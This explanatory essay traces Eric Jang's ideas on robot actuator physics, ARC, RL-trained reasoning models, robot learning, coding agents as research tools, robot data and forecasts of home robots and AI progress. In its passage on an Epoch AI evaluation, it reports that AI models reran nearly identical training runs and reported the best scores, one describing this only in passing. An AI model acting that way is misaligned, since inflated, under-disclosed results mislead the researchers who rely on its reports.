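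He starts with a wheel of mass *m* = 3 kg and radius *r* = 0.4 m, turning at ω = 5 radians per second, a little under one turn per second. An arm on the wheel hits a fixed block and stops dead. The wheel's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to start or stop its rotation, is

*I* = ½*mr*² = ½ × 3 × 0.4² = 0.24 kg m²

and its kinetic energy is

*E* = ½*I*ω² = ½ × 0.24 × 5² = 3 joules

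A 6 kg dog trotting into someone's leg at one meter per second carries the same energy.

Now split the mass into two wheels of 1.5 kg each, with the same radius, and connect them by gears. The first wheel still carries the arm and turns at 5 radians per second. The second plays the part of the motor and turns *G* times faster, where *G* is the gear ratio. Each wheel has half the original inertia, 0.12 kg m², so the total energy is

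*E* = ½ × 0.12 × 5² × (1 + *G*²) = 1.5 × (1 + *G*²) joules

| Arrangement | Wheel with the arm | Motor wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3 kg wheel | 3 J | – | 3 J |
| Two 1.5 kg wheels, 10:1 gear | 1.5 J | 150 J | about 150 J |
| Two 1.5 kg wheels, 100:1 gear | 1.5 J | 15,000 J | about 15,000 J |

The gear ratio is squared because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and the gear multiplies the motor's speed by *G*. The three machines look identical, weigh the same and move their arms at the same speed, but Jang compares the energy in the last one to that of a baseball traveling at 1,000 miles per hour.

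The equal wheels in Jang's example greatly exaggerate the effect in a real robot, where the rotor, the spinning part of a motor, is usually much smaller than the limb it drives. A 0.1 kg rotor with a radius of 2 cm, treated as a solid cylinder, has an inertia of only 0.00002 kg m². Behind a 100:1 gear, with the joint turning at 5 radians per second, it has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, about 1/6,000 as much as Jang's motor wheel.

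Anyone pushing on the joint from outside still feels the rotor's inertia multiplied by *G*², which is 0.2 kg m², nearly as much as the inertia of the whole 3 kg wheel. Northwestern University's *Actuation, Gearing, and Friction* explains that in robot arms generally, a rotor with little inertia of its own can have a large apparent inertia, especially since gear ratios of 100 or more are common.

Engineers accept this because most motors are fast and weak, and a gear trades speed for turning force. 1X instead spent a decade developing motors strong enough to need little gearing. Such motors tend to have bigger rotors, which offsets some of the advantage. A rotor of 0.5 kg with a radius of 5 cm has about 30 times the inertia of the small one, but behind a 5:1 gear it would carry only 0.2 joules at the same joint speed.

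Low gearing helps a home robot most in an unplanned collision, when the software has no time to react and the motor's energy goes partly into the gears and partly into whatever the arm has hit. It doesn't prevent other accidents, such as a robot falling on a child or spilling boiling water. Jang was also writing for the company that made these motors, and he said they had allowed it to be the first to ship humanoids into homes. When he left in January 2026, 1X was still getting NEO ready for the home.

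The physics also affects what robots can learn from watching people. Muscles contain no fast-spinning parts, so a person can slap a light switch without looking and do no damage. A highly geared robot that copied the movement at the same speed might break the switch. Jang advises using a compliant robot, replaying the movements more slowly, or planning the contact forces separately from the positions.

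### Can deep learning do it alone?

The other half of Jang's sentence, that the research already existed, depends on whether neural networks are enough. The best-known challenge to that idea is ARC, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a $1 million prize for solving the puzzles. Chollet argued in an interview with Patel at the launch, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that people who expect language models to lead to AGI are "confusing skill and intelligence".

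A month later Jang published *Questions about ARC Prize*, addressed to anyone who denies that deep learning alone can reach human-level intelligence. His example of deep learning alone was training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the answer directly, one token at a time. He thought most researchers, or at least the largest group of them, disagreed with him.

Jang asks questions meant to make a skeptic say exactly where the approach fails. If human intelligence is computable, some program could solve ARC, perhaps an elegant mixture of logic, search and neural networks. He asks whether someone could translate that program into the weights of a transformer, using a programming language designed for the purpose. A skeptic who says yes has admitted that the right network exists, and can then object only that training would never find those weights, that nobody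 could collect the necessary data, or that the cost would be absurd.

Jang also asks about learning from few examples, which people do well. Engineers could train a network on thousands of small learning problems until it learns new ones well, and if it fails on unfamiliar kinds of problems, they could train it on many kinds. He leaves open whether this would be enough. The difficulty may just become finding enough kinds of problems, since someone still has to supply them.

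The questions are good for exposing vague skepticism, but a careful skeptic can answer the one about translation. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it outputs, while a program that searches through possible rules may need far more steps on a hard puzzle than on an easy one. A network could in principle be deep enough for any fixed number of steps, but it might be too large to build. Even if it could be built, the existence of the right weights would be no evidence that training could find them.

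Knoop and Chollet (2024) took the opposite view that October in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. They wrote that deep learning was not enough to win the prize and proposed combining it with program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that reproduces the examples.

In 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 53% on the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. It scored no more than 3% on a harder second set, ARC-AGI-2, while the average person scored 60%. These early scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do.

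The result on ARC-AGI-1 is evidence against the claim that neural networks could not solve such puzzles at all. It gives less support to Jang's narrower claim about direct prediction. Developers use RL to train today's leading models to reason at length, so a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. It can propose a rule, check it against the examples, reject it and try another. The extra tokens provide the variable amount of computation that direct prediction lacks. Jang can reasonably count this as deep learning, since the model is still a neural network producing one token after another, but Knoop and Chollet can just as reasonably say that the network has learned to search, which is close to what they recommended.

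The winning entries in the prize's own contests were hybrids too. According to ARC Prize, the top-scoring entries in 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time adaptation, adjusting the network to each new puzzle before it answered. A direct test of Jang's claim would require a network to output the finished grid without written reasoning or any such adjustment. Even a perfect score would not show whether the same network could run a household or a research project.

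## Reasoning models, robot data and shorter forecasts in 2026

In February 2026, two weeks after announcing that he was leaving 1X, Jang published *As Rocks May Think*, an essay about how language models learned to reason. In it he moves away from two earlier positions. In 2021 he had discouraged researchers from using RL because of its cost, but by 2026 much of the leading models' reasoning ability came from it. In 2023 he had hoped that a model could improve its answers simply by criticizing them.

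He tested that hope in *Can LLMs Critique and Iterate on Their Own Outputs?*, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4. Jang asked GPT-4 for a poem that does not rhyme, and it wrote one that did. When he asked whether the poem met the assignment, GPT-4 replied that the poem rhymed and wrote another with fewer rhymes. It then multiplied 53,467 by 76,935 and got 4,114,576,045. When Jang asked whether that was correct, it changed the answer to 4,112,858,045, which is also wrong (the product is 4,113,483,645).

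Jang concluded that language models criticize better than they write, though he called his examples anecdotal. He had good reason to expect this, since many problems are easier to check than to solve. He also confirmed that GPT-4 stood by its answers when the numbers were below 20, so it did not always back down, but it may have done so whenever a problem looked hard. To find out, he would have had to show it a correct five-digit product and ask the same question.

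By 2026 he considered this kind of prompting a dead end, because rigorous tests had found no general improvement. He argued that a clever prompt can only activate reasoning ability a model already has, and that models of GPT-4's generation had too little and needed better training.

### Why RL started to work

His example of that training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. Jang reduces the recipe to three parts:

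1. Start with a strong base model, meaning a large model after its first, broad training.
2. Use RL to reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as competition math, coding tasks with tests and logic puzzles.
3. Add a reward for format, so that the model marks off its reasoning from its answer and writes in the language of the question.

The RL algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight are wrong, they are all average and the model learns nothing from them.

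Nobody grades the reasoning itself. Jang compares this to training a network only on where a planet ends up and discovering that it has worked out the laws of physics along the way. He gives four reasons why it worked when earlier attempts had not, and presents them as an outsider's guess:

- Base models had become good enough to produce some coherent reasoning by chance, which gave RL something to reinforce. He considers this the most important reason.
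- The model learned from its own latest attempts. An earlier method, STaR, collected a model's successful answers in bulk and imitated them, but a model that cannot yet solve hard problems has to improve in small steps.
- The rewards came from fixed rules instead of a network trained on human ratings, and practice on a narrow set of checkable problems improved reasoning about other things.
- Companies had enough computing power to generate many long answers from large models.

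The first reason is easy to check with arithmetic. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of eight attempts. At a 20% success rate, the chance is 83%.

Patel made a similar comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast, using an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is" from 100,000 possible words. Showing it the right word conveys log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits of information. Letting it guess and marking the guess right or wrong conveys about 0.0002 bits on average. Once the model is right half the time, both methods convey one bit.

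So an important part of the 2021 argument still holds. Supervised learning on broad data is still by far the more efficient way to take a model from nothing to occasional success. Jang was wrong to expect generalization to provide most of the remaining improvement, because RL then improved these models well beyond what anyone had achieved by asking them for better results. R1-Zero did generalize from math and code to other reasoning, but it became worse at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek needed four more stages of training, alternating between supervised learning and RL, to turn it into a usable product.

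Jang suspects that supervised learning may become more important again, because models have now generated so much reasoning that future base models could learn to reason by training on it directly. This could make RL unnecessary for later models, though much of that reasoning would still come from models trained with RL.

### A robot that learns from its own attempts

RL is harder with robots because every attempt takes real time. The robotics company Physical Intelligence found a method that is close to Jang's 2021 recipe. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, started with a vision-language-action model that had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then improved it in a repeated cycle:

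1. The robot attempts a task. A person records whether it succeeded and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, as BC-Z's operators did.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the recordings to predict how long the robot still needs to finish.
3. A program uses these predictions to label each action as good or bad, and the policy trains on all the actions with the label as an extra input.

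After training, the user asks for good actions. The label depends on an action's advantage, which measures whether things went better than expected over the next *N* steps:

*A* = (reward over *N* steps) + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

*V* is the value function's prediction. Suppose that each step subtracts one point and the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt is 400 steps from finishing. If the prediction falls to 300 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = +50, and the action was good. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 500, the advantage is −150.

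This label is better than using the final result, which gives every action in a lucky attempt the same credit. Because the value function predicts an average outcome, luck after those 50 steps does not affect the label, but luck during them does.

Amin and colleagues call their method RL because the robot improves from rewards and its own experience. But they train the policy with supervised learning on both good and bad examples, as Jang had wanted. In their comparison, this worked significantly better than a more traditional RL update.

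On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The team adapted the model to each task separately, so the results are stronger evidence that RL makes robots reliable than evidence that it makes them general.

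### Agents as scientists

Jang wrote *As Rocks May Think* while rebuilding AlphaGo with Anthropic's Claude. He wrote that coding agents had become "automated scientists". He had created a command that turns a question into an experiment: Claude writes a program, runs it, saves the data and reports the findings and what is still unknown. In one case he asked Claude to run ten experiments in a row on a network of 10 million parameters, using the earlier results to choose each new one. He left investigations running overnight and read the reports in the morning.

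The *AutoGo* code, which Jang released in April, is mainly a place to study this way of working. His best model won 77% of its games against a recent release of KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program. He also found preliminary signs that his networks improve predictably with more training and more computation per move. One practical lesson was to have Claude run the training loop by hand and stop to comment when something looked unstable, which caught problems early.

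He was more cautious on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May. He said agents were very good at tuning a network and running almost any experiment he described, but poor at choosing the next one. They rarely stepped back from an unpromising line of research, and he often had to ask the right question before Claude found a bug in the infrastructure. He thought stronger models might remove these weaknesses.

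Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested newer models on a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the evaluators allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training.

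Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A scientist who does this creates extra work for others, who have to check every result.

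Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training, but neither fully matched it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks, a less favorable view of agents than Jang's. They also found that progress had been exceptionally fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) supports the distinction between pursuing a measurable target, where agents now make progress, and doing open-ended research.

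AI is speeding up research despite these weaknesses. The nonprofit METR investigated Anthropic and published its findings in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

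The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose that implementing and running experiments takes 60% of a project and agents do this part ten times faster. The project then takes 46% as long, a speedup of about 2.2 times. As long as people do the other 40% at the old pace, the speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times. An explosive acceleration would therefore require agents to get better at the parts where Jang found them weak. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would rule this out.

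### How much robot data does a robot need?

Jang had also changed his mind about robot data. In June 2023 he reviewed RoboCat, a DeepMind model that controlled several kinds of robot arm across 253 simulated and real tasks. He wanted to know whether models trained on internet images would soon control robots without special training. If so, he wrote, roboticists should stop wasting their time on real robots. DeepMind had adapted 59 such models to its tasks and tried the best two on real arms, where they did far worse than RoboCat. Jang concluded that real robot data would remain valuable for the foreseeable future. He also used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation data from customers' homes, much as Tesla gathers driving data from its customers' cars.

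At 1X he began to bet on video models, which learn how things move from recordings of the world in general. In a January 2026 update, the company used the 1X World Model to control NEO. The model generates a video of the robot carrying out an instruction, and a second network works out the movements that would produce it. This lets the robot draw on far more experience than any robot has recorded. However, a video can look right and still leave out information the robot needs, such as how hard to grip a cup.

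By September, Jang believed that a model could acquire general ability from one kind of data and learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of another. One of his examples was *EgoScale*, an Nvidia study in which Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, covering 6,015 tasks in homes, shops and factories. Software estimated how each person's wrists and fingers moved, and the model learned to predict those movements. The team then trained it on about 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots doing similar tasks at matching tables. Finally, they trained it on each test task with 100 robot demonstrations, or 20 for rolling up a shirt.

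The tasks were difficult and included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The full method raised the average success rate by 54% over a model without such pretraining. With a single robot demonstration of folding a shirt, the robot succeeded up to 88% of the time, although the second stage had already included other folding.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the amount of human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Each doubling reduced the model's prediction error by about the same amount, and robots did better as the error fell. This steady trend is stronger evidence for varied data than BC-Z provided. But the team ran only about 20 trials per method on most tasks, so a success rate near 50% could be off by some 20 points, and the robot stood still at a table. Jang had noted in his RoboCat review how sensitive such results can be to the physical setup, since bolting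 down a board raised the success rate of one task from 38% to 64%.

His rough figures for what a robotics company trains on in 2026 go far beyond Nvidia's study.

| Data | Typical company, according to Jang | EgoScale |
|---|---|---|
| Video from people's point of view | Millions of hours | 20,854 hours, plus about 50 matched to the robot |
| People using hand-held robot grippers | Hundreds of thousands of hours | – |
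| Teleoperated robots of various kinds | Tens of thousands of hours | 4 hours |
| Demonstrations on the robot in question | Hours | 20 to 100 demonstrations per task |

The phrase "a small amount of robot data" therefore describes only the data from the robot in question. Tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation is at least 80 times what BC-Z used, and nobody has shown that companies could do without it. Zheng and colleagues describe human video as making robot data more effective rather than replacing it. Human video also does not solve the problem of heavily geared motors.

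Human video is much easier to collect, though. Five hundred people wearing cameras at work could record a million hours in a year, without any robots. If such video is enough for robots to learn most household skills, a company gains less from being first to put its robots in homes, and that advantage was part of the appeal of 1X's strategy.

### Home robots by October 2027

Jang brings these developments together in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*. The title borrows a phrase that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses for the steady rise in AI capabilities. Jang expects robotics to scale up as language models did, perhaps in only 12 to 24 months, for three main reasons. First, many more companies are working on the problem, especially in China, where cheap hardware and open models let newcomers start further ahead. Second, companies can train on much the same data whatever their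 robots look like. Third, general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have begun to do robotic tasks "quite competently" without special training, which the image models of 2023 could not do.

These are good reasons to expect faster progress, but the essay contains no measurements showing that robot ability is growing exponentially. Nvidia's result doesn't show it either, because when each doubling of the data brings the same improvement, a company has to keep doubling its data to improve at a steady rate. Going from 20,000 hours to a million is also a bigger jump than the range Nvidia tested.

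In a talk in April, Jang predicted that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on the market in October 2027, and that a dozen or more companies would soon follow. He expects the first robots to put objects away, fold laundry and do a few party tricks. He thinks they will interest a few thousand enthusiasts but will not replace a human worker. He expects later versions to become useful, and then economically disruptive.

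The date is surprisingly late for someone who had just left 1X. In February he had written that people could already pre-order a general-purpose home humanoid. He evidently did not expect NEO, or rivals from companies such as Figure and Tesla, to count as general-purpose products for another year and a half. He set no test for what would count, such as a list of chores and a success rate in homes the robot has never seen, so a company could meet the deadline with a robot that can only fold laundry without help.

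### Can anyone change the curve?

At the end of *As Rocks May Think*, Jang wrote that the predictions in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* now seemed "plausible, if not likely". *Situational Awareness* is a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AI to automate AI research by about 2027 and to become far more capable than people soon afterward. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate has since put progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. *AI 2027* has two endings, including one in which humanity dies, and Jang did not say which he found plausible.

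In September he suggested that nobody could do much about the pace of AI progress. Taken literally, he wrote, a smooth exponential means that no single agent can alter it, any more than one atom can alter a chemical reaction. Progress would continue even if a lab shut down and its staff protested outside OpenAI and Anthropic. He supported this with long-run trends, such as the steady growth of the richest economies over nearly 250 years.

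He is probably right about a typical lab, since its competitors would carry on and could hire its researchers. But a rule that binds every lab would also restrain those competitors, so the weakness of one lab acting alone is little evidence of what governments could do together. No chemical company could have ended the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, by leaving the business, but production fell almost to zero after governments agreed in 1987 to limit it.

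Jang writes that capability, in aggregate, tracks computing power, which governments could limit. The largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make and few can afford, so the industry is much less like a gas than his comparison suggests. An agreement to limit computing power would still be hard to reach and enforce, particularly between the United States and China, and it would become harder as more companies learned to do the same work with less. Robotics would be even harder to restrain, because by his account it already has many strong companies, cheap hardware and open models.
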